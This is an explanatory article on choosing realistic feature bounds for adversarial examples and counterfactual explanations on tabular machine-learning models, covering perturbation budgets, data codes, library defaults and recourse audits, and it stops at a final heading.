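# Realistic Feature Bounds for Adversarial and Counterfactual Examples on Tabular Data

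## What feature bounds are and why tabular data needs them

A tabular model is a machine-learning model whose input is one row of named columns, such as income, age and loan term. Banks use such models to screen loan applications, and hospitals use them to help with diagnosis. Two research fields study these models by altering a row until the prediction changes. In security research, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model's prediction wrong. In research on explaining automated decisions, a counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a person's record that would have received a different prediction, given to that person to explain the decision. A feature bound is the lowest and highest value that the changed record may take in one column. Together, the bounds form a box, which is the set of records whose values all lie within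 the bounds for their columns.

A small loan model shows what can go wrong without them. Suppose a lender computes

score = 0.05 · income − 0.10 · debt − 1.0

with income and debt in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 1.5 − 2.0 − 1.0 = −1.5, a refusal. Cutting the debt to 5 would supply the missing 1.5, and so would doubling the income to 60. But a record with an income of 0 and a debt of −10 also scores exactly 0, and nobody owes minus ten thousand dollars.

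### One search problem, two uses

Write x for the original record, f for the model, d for a measure of distance between records and S for the set of permitted records. Both fields then look for a record x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ ∈ S.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning with a version of this problem in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They held the trained model fixed and adjusted the input to minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the desired prediction. They raised the weight λ until the prediction was close enough to y′. They knew that security researchers already had algorithms for this, and called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) used a single search to produce both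 explanations and robustness scores.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat them as formally equivalent and attribute the difference to the meaning of the features, since a person can make sense of a change in income but not of a change in 784 pixel values. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees, arguing that a perfect classifier would still have counterfactuals, since some nearby input belongs to another class, but no adversarial examples, because nothing fools it. An adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, or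 it may include changes that weren't needed to alter the prediction, whereas an attacker can use any record that is close enough.

"Close enough" means within the perturbation budget ε, the largest total change allowed from the original record x. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example as a record within distance ε of x whose prediction differs from the true label. If the model was right about x and the true label stays the same after the change, such a record exists when the smallest change that flips the prediction is no larger than ε. The second condition is easy to overlook, and it can fail even when only one column changes. In the paper's example, an applicant goes from employed to unemployed, which raises the applicant's risk, so a refusal may well be correct.

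Adversarial and counterfactual examples also differ in who uses them. In Freiesleben's loan example, a refused applicant learns that she would have obtained the loan with 5,000 euros more salary and one fewer outstanding loan, and she could act on that. She could also claim two more pets on the form than she has, if the model happens to reward pets and the bank never checks. An attacker alters the record in this way to cause an error, while an honest applicant has to change the facts. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and counts only changes to features that the person can change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates the question of what profile would have led to the loan, which a counterfactual answers, from the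 question of what actions would have led to that profile. Answering the second question also requires some account of how one feature affects another.

So the permitted set S depends on the use. For an attack, it should contain the records that the attacker could submit without detection, and for recourse, it should contain the records that could become true of the applicant.

### From pixels to columns

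Image researchers could mostly ignore S because every pixel has the same fixed scale, commonly 0 to 255, which they rescale to 0 to 1. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, observe that this range is the only constraint on an image apart from the budget. An attack can satisfy it by projection, which moves a proposed record to a permitted one. For images, this means clipping values above 1 to 1 and those below 0 to 0. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) likewise contrasts images, for which clipping is sufficient, with tables, which mix continuous, integer and categorical columns that can each have their own range.

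Columns in a table use different units, so the same numerical change can mean very different things. A change of 1 could be a thousand dollars in an income column, a year in an age column or a different category in a yes/no column. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search gave the race column, coded 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed the grade average instead, to −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. The exam score spans a much wider range than the grade average, so a small numerical change in the grade average was a huge change in real terms. Dividing each column's squared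 change by that column's spread brought the grades back to believable values in all five of their examples. Rescaling doesn't guarantee realistic values, however, because it penalizes distant values without forbidding them.

Image attacks still produce such records on tabular data. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks against CatBoost, a tree-based model they had trained to detect network intrusions. One input, the connection state, was one-hot encoded as a group of 0/1 columns, exactly one of which should be 1. After an unconstrained run of HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, values in those columns reached 247,739. The 1,000 test records should have contained 1,000 active categories in total, but they contained more than 8,000.

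### Five restrictions that are easy to confuse

"Realistic" can refer to any of several limits, and a record can satisfy four of the following while breaking the fifth.

| Restriction | What it limits | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget (ε) | The total change from the original record | With a budget of 10, cutting debt from 20 to 5 |
| Range (the feature bound) | The lowest and highest value in a column | A debt of −10 |
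| Data type | The form of a value: continuous, whole number or category | Going from 5 credit cards to 0.5 |
| Mutability | Whether the attacker or the person may change the feature at all | Lowering an applicant's age from 22 to 20 |
| Relational constraint | Combinations of values in two or more columns | 12 open accounts out of 9 accounts in total |

The last four are domain constraints, which are rules that real records obey. A record is feasible if it satisfies every domain constraint a study states. Simonetto and colleagues use the same four and treat the budget separately.

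Readers used to image research are most likely to confuse budget and range, since both limit size. A budget limits how far a value can move from where it starts in a given record, while a range sets the same minimum and maximum for every record. An applicant with a debt of 5 and a budget of 15 could reach a debt of −10 within budget, and only a range that starts at 0 prevents this. Conversely, an income of 150 may be well within range but far outside the budget of someone who earns 30.

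A range also allows every value between its ends. Wachter and colleagues noticed that capping the race column to the interval from 0 to 1, as adversarial work usually does, would still have allowed the fractional values. Excluding them requires a data-type rule.

Mutability is a separate constraint from a feature's permitted range. The documentation of DiCE, an open-source library that generates counterfactuals, calls permitted ranges "one of the simplest forms of feasibility" but notes that they can fail, since 20 is a valid age but a 22-year-old cannot become 20. The library therefore has one setting for the range of each feature and another for which features may vary. Some features can change in only one direction, and Ustun and colleagues give the example of a column for holding a doctorate, which can change from false to true but not back. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish features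 that a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score. Mutability also depends on who is making the change, because an attacker may be able to misstate a field that an honest applicant cannot alter. Mathematically, an immutable feature has a bound of zero width around its present value, which may be why people confuse mutability with range. However, that bound applies to one record, while a range usually applies to all of them.

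### Impossible records and extrapolation

One reason for bounds is that a record outside them may be impossible. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, gives the examples of transaction amounts, which must stay positive, and category columns, which must stay valid. A system can often reject a record that breaks such rules before the model runs. If it does, an attack that changes the prediction by using a negative amount poses no threat. A counterfactual explanation that depends on a negative amount is also useless to the applicant.

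Other records outside the bounds are possible but unlike anything in the training data, such as an applicant with an income of five million dollars when the largest in the data was 200,000. The model has to extrapolate for such a record, and how it does so depends more on the type of model than on any evidence about rich applicants.

A decision tree compares one column at a time with a threshold. Above the highest threshold for income, its prediction no longer changes with income, so it is the same for 300,000 dollars as for 300 million. The *Decision Trees* chapter of the user guide for scikit-learn, a Python library, lists this as a disadvantage of trees because their predictions are piecewise constant and so "not good at extrapolation". Ensembles, which add up or average many trees, behave the same way.

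Training procedures normally place thresholds between values that occur in the data. If a flipped record's income exceeds the largest training value, lowering it to that value therefore leaves every comparison in every tree unchanged. The prediction stays flipped, and the record is no farther from the original, provided the original lay within the data. So if the box is the only restriction, bounds at the training minimum and maximum never lengthen the shortest flip of a tree ensemble. This also suggests that the size of the value 247,739 had little effect in the intrusion study. If the trees split those columns as ordinary numbers, they treated it the same as a 1, and it mattered more that a record could have several connection states at once.

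A ReLU network, by contrast, can learn a curve inside the training data but continues in a nearly straight line outside it. Its units output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged, so its output is made of linear pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained such networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. Along directions leading away from the origin, R² was always above 0.99. They also proved, for a two-layer network under idealised training, that the slope in any such direction approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The networks could extrapolate linear functions if the training data covered all directions, but they did much worse when some columns held only positive values, as raw income and debt columns do.

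The model's confidence doesn't show when an input is far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers almost always make high-confidence predictions on such inputs. An unbounded search can therefore find an input that flips the prediction with high confidence, even though the model had no training data near it.

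Even within feature bounds, a flipped prediction may not be sensible. Freiesleben argues that the dangerous adversarial examples are realistic records missing from the model's training data, and many of those lie within any reasonable bounds. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2021) note in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* that some adversarial and counterfactual methods go further and search only where real data lie.

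### The nested-sets rule

Suppose that one permitted set, B, lies inside a larger one, A. For any permitted set S, let m(S) be the shortest distance from x to a record in S with a different prediction, and let m(S) be infinite if S contains no such record. Then

if B ⊆ A, m(B) ≥ m(A).

Every record in B that flips the prediction is also in A, so the best flip in A is at least as good as the best flip in B. Applying the same argument to each record in a test set shows that shrinking the permitted set cannot increase the number of records with a flip within budget ε.

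The rule holds for any type of model, but it requires an exact search and the same distance and budget in both cases. It does not cover two sets that only partly overlap. In optimisation, the search over A is called a relaxation of the search over B. If the best record in A lies in B, it is also the best record in B.

To apply the rule to the loan applicant, we can measure distance as the absolute change in income plus the absolute change in debt, both in thousands of dollars.

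- With no bounds, the shortest flip cuts the debt from 20 to 5, a distance of 15.
- Requiring debt to be at least 0 changes nothing, because the record with a debt of 5 already complies.
- Suppose the lender's past customers all owed at least 10, and the analyst takes 10 as the lower bound. The debt can now fall only to 10, which adds 1.0 to the score, and income must rise to 40 to supply the other 0.5. The distance is 20.
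- Add an upper bound of 35 on income, and the best possible score is 1.75 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.25. No flip exists.

The scoring formula was the same for every set. With a budget of 15, a robustness test would report a successful attack under the first two sets and none under the others. Measured robustness therefore depends on both the model and the permitted set, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without the set used to measure it.

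A tighter set makes a model look safer in a security test and harsher in a study of recourse. Ustun and colleagues prove that, under a linear classifier that can give either prediction, everyone has recourse if no feature has a bound and each person can change at least one feature with a nonzero weight. In the loan model, an applicant needs 20,000 dollars of extra income for each missing point, so without a ceiling on income, any refused applicant can in principle earn enough. Once features have bounds, a classifier with even one immutable feature may leave some people with no recourse.

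Real attacks are rarely exact, so the rule can appear to fail. In the intrusion study, Silva and colleagues found that HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the predictions without constraints and 42.9% with them, a drop consistent with the rule. But they applied the constraints only after the attack, by rounding values and leaving one active category in each group. The 42.9% counts only the changes that survived this repair, and a search that respected the constraints from the start might have found more. A2PM, another attack in the same study, applies constraints during the search, with the categorical columns and limits on numerical change as settings. It changed 89.2% of the predictions on the same records, more than HopSkipJump did without constraints. An unconstrained attack could also have changed every prediction that A2PM changed, so HopSkipJump must have missed some.

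## Taking bounds from the training data

In the loan example, an analyst set the lower bound on debt at 10 because none of the lender's past customers had owed less. This method needs no expert and works for any numeric column, and several libraries apply it automatically. But the data include only the records somebody collected. Perhaps the lender never advertised to people with smaller debts, in which case a debt of 5 is possible and the bound is wrong.

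### Preparing the columns

An analyst should compute the bounds from the training split alone. If the test records are included, none of them can fall outside a minimum–maximum range, and the analyst loses the simplest check for bounds that are too narrow, which is to count the held-out records outside them. Software leaves this choice to the user. The R package *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023) generates counterfactual explanations. According to its manual, a column's default lower bound is its minimum in whatever data the user attached to the model, so a user who attaches the full dataset gets bounds computed partly from the test records.

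The bounds should be in original units, such as years or dollars, because they are hard to judge after rescaling. If a pipeline rescales ages from 17–90 to 0–1, a value of 1.2 means an age of almost 105, though it looks like a small overshoot. After choosing a lower bound L and an upper bound U in years, the analyst can convert them with the pipeline's own transformation. For a column standardised with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they become (L − μ)/σ and (U − μ)/σ.

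Min–max scaling computes (x − min)/(max − min), which maps each column's training minimum to 0 and its training maximum to 1. Anyone who then clips every column to [0, 1], as image researchers do, is using the training range as the feature bound, perhaps without noticing.

Missing-value codes have to be removed before a feature's minimum and maximum are computed. Many datasets mark a missing value with a number such as −9 or 999, and a program that looks for the lowest or highest value will return that code.

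Ustun and colleagues point out that binary, ordinal and categorical features have bounds by definition, so setting them requires no data. A claim that somebody has no recourse therefore depends only on the bounds for the remaining changeable features, such as income or the number of credit cards.

### Choosing the range

The simplest bounds are each feature's minimum and maximum in the training data. No training record falls outside them, there is no setting to tune, and the analyst can justify each bound by pointing to a real person who had that value. But each bound depends on a single row, which may contain an error.

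Percentile bounds are much less sensitive to single rows than min–max bounds. With the 1st and 99th percentiles, the analyst ignores the lowest and highest 1% of a column's values and takes the minimum and maximum of the rest. One absurd value among 1,000 hardly moves either bound, but the method discards genuine extreme values too. The percentile box also lies inside the min–max box, so by the nested-sets rule its shortest flip is at least as long.

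Ustun and colleagues prefer loose bounds for recourse audits because bounds that are too tight lead the auditor to wrongly conclude that a person has no options. They measure the cost of a change in percentiles. If the lowest-cost successful change has a cost of 0.25, the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. An auditor can then allow every feature to move by up to 99 percentiles, run the audit once, and count how many people need a shift of more than 50 or more than 90 percentiles. A person who could get a loan only by becoming one of the richest applicants still counts as having recourse, but the audit shows the high cost.

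A third option is to set the bounds at the mean plus or minus some number of standard deviations, usually two or three. If a column follows a normal distribution, three standard deviations cover 99.7% of values. For any distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that no more than 1/9 of values, or 11%, lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. But money columns are rarely symmetric. If debts have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, in thousands of dollars, the three-deviation window runs from −40 to 80. It includes the record with a debt of −10, which the bounds were supposed to exclude, and excludes a genuine debt of 90. Because such a window can extend past the data at one end and cut some of them off at the other, the nested-sets rule usually can't compare it with the min–max box.

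Some methods centre the window on the person's own value instead. The R package by Dandl and colleagues includes MOC, a genetic search that improves a population of random candidates over many generations. One of its settings draws only the starting candidates from within one standard deviation of the original value in each numeric column. Such a window moves with the record, so it is a budget for each column rather than a feature bound.

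An analyst can also compute a separate range for each class, as the A2PM attack does. The argument for this is strongest in security, because a disguised network attack still has to work as an attack, and the values seen in past attacks are some evidence of what works. It is less clear which class to use for a counterfactual. The range of approved applicants would keep the suggested record similar to those of people who got loans, while the range of refused applicants might rule out the values that lead to approval. Either range lies inside the range of the whole dataset, so using it can lengthen the shortest flip but can't shorten it. Splitting the data also leaves fewer rows for estimating each bound, and a rare class such as fraud can have very few.

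### How often genuine records fall outside

Suppose a continuous column has n training values, and a new record arrives from the same source. The new value and the n old ones are n + 1 values in no special order, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The new value therefore exceeds all the others with probability 1/(n + 1), and by the same argument it is the smallest with probability 1/(n + 1). Adding the two gives the probability that it falls outside the observed range:

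2/(n + 1).

The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. With 1,000 training rows the probability is 0.2%, which sounds negligible, but a record stays in the box only if all its values do. For d independent columns, the probability that a genuine record breaks at least one bound is

1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))ᵈ.

With 1,000 training rows and 30 independent columns, a new record has about a 5.8% chance of falling outside the training minimum or maximum in at least one column. Bounds at the 1st and 99th percentiles exclude 2% of values in each column by design, so under the same assumption about 45% of real records (1 − 0.98³⁰) would count as unrealistic.

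| Bounds | Genuine values outside, one column | Genuine records outside, 30 independent columns |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max, 100 rows | 2.0% | 45% |
| Min–max, 1,000 rows | 0.20% | 5.8% |
| Min–max, 10,000 rows | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| 1st–99th percentile | 2.0% | 45% |
| 0.1st–99.9th percentile | 0.20% | 5.8% |
| Mean ± 3 standard deviations, normal data | 0.27% | 7.8% |

Real columns depend on each other. People with high incomes tend to have high credit limits too, so violations cluster in the same records and fewer records are affected. Whatever the dependence, the figure for 1,000 rows stays between 0.2%, the figure for a single column, and 30 × 0.2% = 6.0%. For the 1st–99th percentile bounds, the range is 2% to 60%. Ties also make violations less likely. A new borrower aged 90 doesn't break a bound of 90, so for columns of whole numbers the formula gives an upper limit on the probability of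 a violation. For a yes/no column with both answers in the data, the true probability is zero.

The formula also gives an average over the training sets that an analyst might have drawn. In about 4% of sets of 1,000 rows, the range of a given column leaves out more than 0.5% of the population, over twice the average.

An analyst can work backwards from an acceptable loss to a percentile. To exclude at most 5% of genuine records over 30 independent columns, the bounds on each column can exclude at most 1 − 0.95^(1/30), or 0.17%, of its values, which puts them at roughly the 0.09th and 99.91st percentiles. With fewer than about 1,170 training rows, even the minimum and maximum exclude more than 0.17% of new values on average, so no percentile bound would meet the target.

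An attacker may be able to submit a record that is ordinary for the business but falls outside the box, and a robustness test that stays inside the box will miss it. If a person's own record starts outside the box, projection would move it before the search begins. One simple fix is to widen the bound for that person until it includes their current value. A lender that clipped incoming applications to percentile bounds would also alter a large share of the honest ones.

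DiCE checks for some of these cases. It raises an error if the person's record contains a category outside the dataset. It also raises an error if a numeric value lies outside a range the user set, but only when the user has not allowed that feature to vary.

### Codes that look like numbers

Adult is a file of census records that researchers often use to test models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its capital-gain column runs from 0 to 99,999. Hugging Face, which hosts a copy, rounds the maximum to 100k. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, the usual source of the file, lists the column only as continuous. OpenML, another repository, counts 1,836 missing values in the employer-type column and none in capital-gain.

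Nothing in those entries would stop an analyst from using 99,999 as the upper bound, but the values in the column are suspicious. In the training file of 32,561 rows, 159 people have a capital gain of exactly 99,999, and the next-highest value is 41,310. This looks like a cap, with the census recording every larger gain as 99,999, though it could also be a placeholder. A cap would mean that those people had large gains of unknown size, while a placeholder would tell us nothing about their gains. In both cases, the min–max range permits values such as 50,000 or 70,000 dollars that do not appear in the file. The column is described as continuous, but OpenML counts only 119 distinct values in it.

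Give Me Some Credit, a competition dataset with 150,000 borrowers, has three columns that count late payments. The data dictionary on OpenML defines one as the number of times in the last two years that the borrower was 60 to 89 days late. In 269 rows, the value is 96 or 98. A borrower with one loan and monthly payments has only 24 chances to be late in two years, so these values are almost certainly codes, but the dictionary lists the column's type as integer. Ustun and colleagues used upper bounds of 4, 2 and 3 for payments 30–59, 60–89 and 90 or more days late, which keep any search well below the codes.

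The codes may still have affected the model. In the baseline credit model that Ustun and colleagues trained, a higher score means a lower risk of financial distress. The coefficients for the three late-payment columns are −0.51, +0.85 and −0.37, so being 60 to 89 days late raises the score. For a 28-year-old applicant, their method lists going from zero such late payments to one as a possible change. The three coefficients add up to almost zero, as might be expected if the training data included the rows with 96 or 98 in all three columns, because those rows would get a moderate score only if the coefficients nearly canceled. Other causes are possible, but the example is a reason to remove codes before training the model, not only before computing bounds.

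HELOC, a dataset of about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit released by the credit-scoring company FICO, uses negative codes: −9 for no credit record, −8 for no usable accounts or inquiries, and −7 for a condition that doesn't apply. Treating these codes as numbers sets the lower bound of a column such as "months since most recent delinquency" to −9. Credit bureaus use even lower codes. Experian's *Attributes Detailed Documentation* gives −999 as the default value for an applicant's age in years. An analyst who took the minimum of that column could get a box that includes ages down to −999.

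Percentile bounds remove a code only if the code is rarer than the tail they cut off. The value 99,999 appears in 0.49% of the Adult training rows, and the codes 96 and 98 appear in 0.18% of the rows in Give Me Some Credit. A bound at the 99th percentile excludes these codes, but a bound at the 99.9th percentile, which keeps far more genuine records, does not. In HELOC, 588 of the 10,459 rows (about 5.6%) consist entirely of −9, so the 1st percentile of every column is no higher than −9.

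Deleting the codes can destroy information, because some of them indicate a good payment history. An applicant with −7 for months since the last delinquency has never been delinquent, even though −7 is lower than the 0 of someone who missed a payment this month. Similarly, a loan survey catalogued by DataFirst, a South African data service, uses 97 for "I have never missed a payment on my loan" in a question about why borrowers missed payments. It is better to blank out the code, record its meaning in a separate yes/no column, and compute the bounds from the remaining values. A search may then change the new column only if that column is treated as mutable.

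Automatic checks for missing data don't find these codes. DiCE won't explain a record with missing values until the user fills them in, but it accepts a −9 because that is an ordinary number. An analyst has to read the documentation and look at the column. Warning signs include a maximum that many rows share, a wide gap below it, and the same odd value in several columns of one row. A code can also fall within the genuine range, such as 99 in an age column. It then changes no bound, and the only sign of it is an unusual number of 99-year-olds.

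### Outliers, drift and people missing from the data

A single typing error can reverse the result of a recourse audit. The loan applicant had no recourse when debt had to stay at 10 or more and income at 35 or less. Suppose 35 is the highest income in the data, and a clerk enters one customer's income as 350 instead of 35. The upper bound rises to 350, which allows the income of 40 that the applicant needs, so the result changes from no recourse to recourse. The same error would loosen the perturbation budget for a tester who sets it as a share of each column's range, one of two options in Robust Intelligence's *RIME Adversarial*. Percentile bounds would hardly change, but they would also exclude a customer's real income of 350, and no formula can distinguish it from a typing error.

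Percentiles also can't remove an error that is common. For Give Me Some Credit, Ustun and colleagues list an upper bound of 5,003 for the ratio of debt payments to income. A borrower at that bound would owe 5,003 dollars a month for every dollar of monthly income. Values like this probably come from rows with no usable income figure, and there are too many of them to remove by trimming a small tail.

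Even genuine extremes can lead to unrealistic explanations. In the DiCE tutorial *Generating counterfactual explanations without access to training data*, the user enters the ranges by hand: 17 to 90 for age and 1 to 99 for weekly working hours. These match the extremes that Hugging Face shows for Adult. The tutorial then asks what would have to change for a 22-year-old who works 45 hours a week to have a predicted income above 50,000 dollars. One of the four answers from a neural network is to be 90 years old, have a doctorate and work 99 hours a week. The age and hours are both at their upper bounds. Somebody in the census data was 90 and somebody reported 99 hours, but the bounds don't show whether they were the same person.

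Bounds also go out of date, because the 2/(n + 1) formula assumes that new records come from the same distribution as the old ones, and over time they don't. If incomes grow by 3% a year, a customer whose income of 200,000 dollars set the upper bound will earn about 269,000 ten years later just by keeping pace with everyone else. The records in Adult date from 1994, so its dollar columns are a poor guide to present-day limits. An analyst can easily detect this drift by tracking the share of incoming records that fall outside the bounds each month. If the share climbs well above what the formula predicts, the analyst should recompute the bounds, and probably retrain the model too.

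Selection rules can exclude some people from a dataset. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page lists the conditions for including a record, among them an age above 16 and more than zero working hours a week. The observed minimums of 17 years and 1 hour therefore come from these rules. A person who is out of work and reports 0 hours falls outside these bounds, however many rows the dataset has.

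Ustun and colleagues tested what happens when a lender's data leave out young borrowers. They trained one credit model on 112,500 records from Give Me Some Credit and another on the same records without the 14,380 people under 35. They then audited both on a sample that included young adults, with thresholds set so that each model approved the same share of people. The median young adult who was refused credit could obtain it by moving features by at most 14 percentiles each under the first model and 66 under the second.

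Both models had the same permitted changes, so the entire difference came from the models. Bounds computed from the reduced data could have added a second disadvantage. The minimum age would have been 35 or higher, which would have put every young applicant outside the bounds, and the ranges of other columns might also have shifted.

Auditing more rows of the same dataset doesn't reveal the problem. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) points out that checking recourse one record at a time can verify it only for the available data. The paper's method instead searches a whole region of possible records for areas where nobody can change the prediction. An analyst still has to decide how far the region extends, and if they use the training minimum and maximum, the search may also leave out the people missing from the data.

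### What software does when the user sets nothing

Many users never set a range, so a library's default often becomes the feature bound. By default, DiCE uses each feature's range in the training data. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) does the same in a method that finds counterfactuals for neural networks by following the model's gradient. The program also lets the user hold a feature constant or restrict it to one direction, so that age, for example, can only increase.

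The Alibi library instead uses a default range of −10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ for every feature, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.counterfactual* page. The explainer's "fit" function, where a program would usually learn from data, ignores any data the user passes in. The default range therefore allows a debt of −10 and an age of 300. Users can supply a separate range for each column, and for tabular data they need to, because the default is too wide to be a useful limit in practice.

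The project page for actionable-recourse, the library that accompanies the work of Ustun and colleagues, doesn't give the rule the program uses to set default bounds. The published bounds suggest that it uses percentiles. For example, the age range for Give Me Some Credit is 24 to 87, although the file includes borrowers over 100. The page's example replaces some defaults by hand and sets the upper limit for the total number of months overdue to 100. In the paper, the upper limit for a column of the same name is 32.

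| Tool | Default range for a numeric column | How the user can change it |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | Range in the training data | A permitted range for each feature |
| reachml | Lowest and highest value in the supplied dataset | A lower and upper bound for each feature |
| actionable-recourse | Set automatically from the supplied data, probably by percentile | Bounds for each feature |
| R package of Dandl and colleagues: MOC and WhatIf | Observed minimum and maximum | Lists of lower and upper bounds |
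| R package of Dandl and colleagues: NICE | No bounds, but new values come from an observed record | No setting |
| GradCFA, by Sanderson and colleagues | Observed minimum and maximum | A range for each feature |
| Alibi's Counterfactual, by Seldon | −10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ | One range for all features, or one for each |

In the R package, the default bounds are each feature's observed minimum and maximum, and only MOC depends on them, because it generates new values. WhatIf returns the most similar existing record that has the desired prediction, and that record is always within the bounds. NICE starts from a similar existing record and copies its values into the person's record one at a time until the prediction changes. Its numeric values therefore also stay within the observed range, but it can copy a code such as 99,999 if the existing record contains one.

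Tools also differ in how they handle categories that nobody in the data has. DiCE rejects a starting record with such a category. reachml, a library that checks whether people have recourse by listing every record they could reach, allows such categories. Its introductory example has three people and three job types, and nobody has the third job. The library still treats the column for that job as a yes/no feature with a range of 0 to 1, and the records that the first person could reach include the third job. This seems sensible, since three people without a job type are little evidence that nobody can have it.

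For numeric columns, though, reachml does infer bounds from just three people. In the example, the column for years since the last default has values of 5, 0 and 21, so the library infers a range of 0 to 21. For three continuous values, the formula puts half of new values outside the observed range. The user has set this column to increase by at most one year, because waiting is the only way to change it. Waiting a year would take the person with 21 years to 22, above the upper bound, so the library would treat that change as impossible.

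The documentation warns users about this default setting and raises the bound on years since default to 100 with one line of code. The maximum age, inferred from the same three people, is 52. The example links the two columns, so each year of waiting also adds a year of age. The person with 21 years since default is already 52, so any wait would take them past the age bound. An analyst adapting the example should therefore check the age bound too, and the right bound for either column can't be determined from the data.

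## Setting bounds from domain knowledge and from the person concerned

The meaning of a column often provides a bound when the data can't. A week has 168 hours, so weekly working hours lie between 0 and 168, although the census records in Adult run only from 1 to 99. Other bounds come from the data dictionary. One credit-card dataset that Ustun and colleagues used has a column for the number of months with low spending over the last six months, which can only be a whole number from 0 to 6. The law also sets some bounds. If nobody under 18 can sign a loan contract, 18 is the lowest useful age for a loan model, whatever the age of the youngest customer.

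*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych et al., 2023) calls limits of this kind inherent constraints, which apply to everyone and which an analyst can find in a data dictionary. Personal constraints apply to one individual, such as an applicant who lives on a fixed pension and cannot raise her income.

Inherent limits are hard to dispute but often very wide. An upper bound of 168 working hours per week allows a record of somebody who never sleeps. An expert might lower it to 100, which is more realistic, but somebody else could reasonably prefer 80 or 120.

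Wide bounds are less of a problem when the analyst is looking for people with no recourse, because the records that one person can reach all lie within the inherent limits, which hold for everyone. If no record within the inherent limits would get an applicant the loan, then by the nested-sets rule no record within her personal limits would either. The reverse doesn't follow, because a record can be possible in general but out of her reach. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using an audit with inherent constraints to flag harmful models, but not to certify models as safe.

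### Limits on the value and limits on the change

The feature bounds so far have limited the values a column may take. Bounds can also limit how far a value may move from its present one. Either kind can be inherent or personal.

| | Limit on the value | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Holds for everyone | Working hours between 0 and 168 a week | Age cannot fall |
| Holds for one person | A loan of at least 12,000 dollars, because less would not cover the purchase | Income may rise by at most 6,000 dollars |

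The two kinds combine easily. Let L and U be the bounds on the value, p the largest permitted fall and q the largest permitted rise. A person whose present value is x can then reach any value from

max(L, x − p) to min(U, x + q).

If incomes must lie between $0 and $200,000 and may rise by at most $6,000 but not fall, someone who earns $30,000 can reach up to $36,000, and someone who earns $198,000 can reach up to $200,000. A bound on the value can also be rewritten as a limit on the change, and Kothari and colleagues express all their constraints this way. If a person's number of accounts, x, must lie between 0 and 10, the change must lie between −x and 10 − x, so a person with 7 accounts can close up to 7 or open up to 3.

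Limits on how much each feature can change can remove recourse even when the bounds on its values are wide. The loan applicant from the first section earns 30, owes 20 and scores −1.5. With incomes up to 200 and debts down to 0 allowed, the smallest change that flips the decision cuts her debt by 15. If she can repay at most 12, her debt falls to 8, which adds 1.2 points, and her income must rise by 6 to add the remaining 0.3. If her income can rise by only 5, she has no recourse, even though the value bounds contain many records that the lender would approve.

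These limits need a time period. A raise of 6,000 dollars may be the most somebody can expect in one year but not in five. A count of late payments over the last two years can fall, but only as old late payments pass the two-year mark. Ustun and colleagues list going from one payment 30–59 days late to none as a possible change for their 28-year-old applicant. She may be able to do that by waiting, but not by next month.

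### What an attacker can influence

For an attack, the limits should come from a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. A tester can start by asking who supplies each value. On a loan application, the applicant enters the income and the purpose of the loan, a credit bureau supplies the late payments, and the lender's own system records the time of the application. An attacker can misstate the income and purpose directly but would have to break into the bureau's records to change the late payments. FraudBench encodes such decisions in attacker masks, which mark the columns an attacker may alter.

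The form's own validation is a better guide to how far each of those values can go than the range of past customers, because an attacker need not resemble past customers. If the form accepts any income up to $9,999,999, that is the upper bound, unless the lender checks payslips above some lower figure. Limits on how a value can change may not apply at all. For example, applicants cannot become younger, but they can enter a false date of birth if nobody compares it with an identity document.

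Applicants can make some changes that don't improve their ability to repay. Ustun and colleagues call the features involved "ancillary" and give social media presence as an example. They suggest running one audit in which people can change only features that causally affect creditworthiness, and another in which they can also change at least one ancillary feature. The difference in the effort required shows how much applicants can gain by manipulation. Kothari and colleagues use one procedure for both recourse and attacks, with a different set of permitted changes for each. A prediction that nobody can change may shut a person out of credit, but it is what the operator wants in content moderation, because a malicious user shouldn't be able to get a post through by altering irrelevant details.

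### Why bounds can decide whether anyone has recourse

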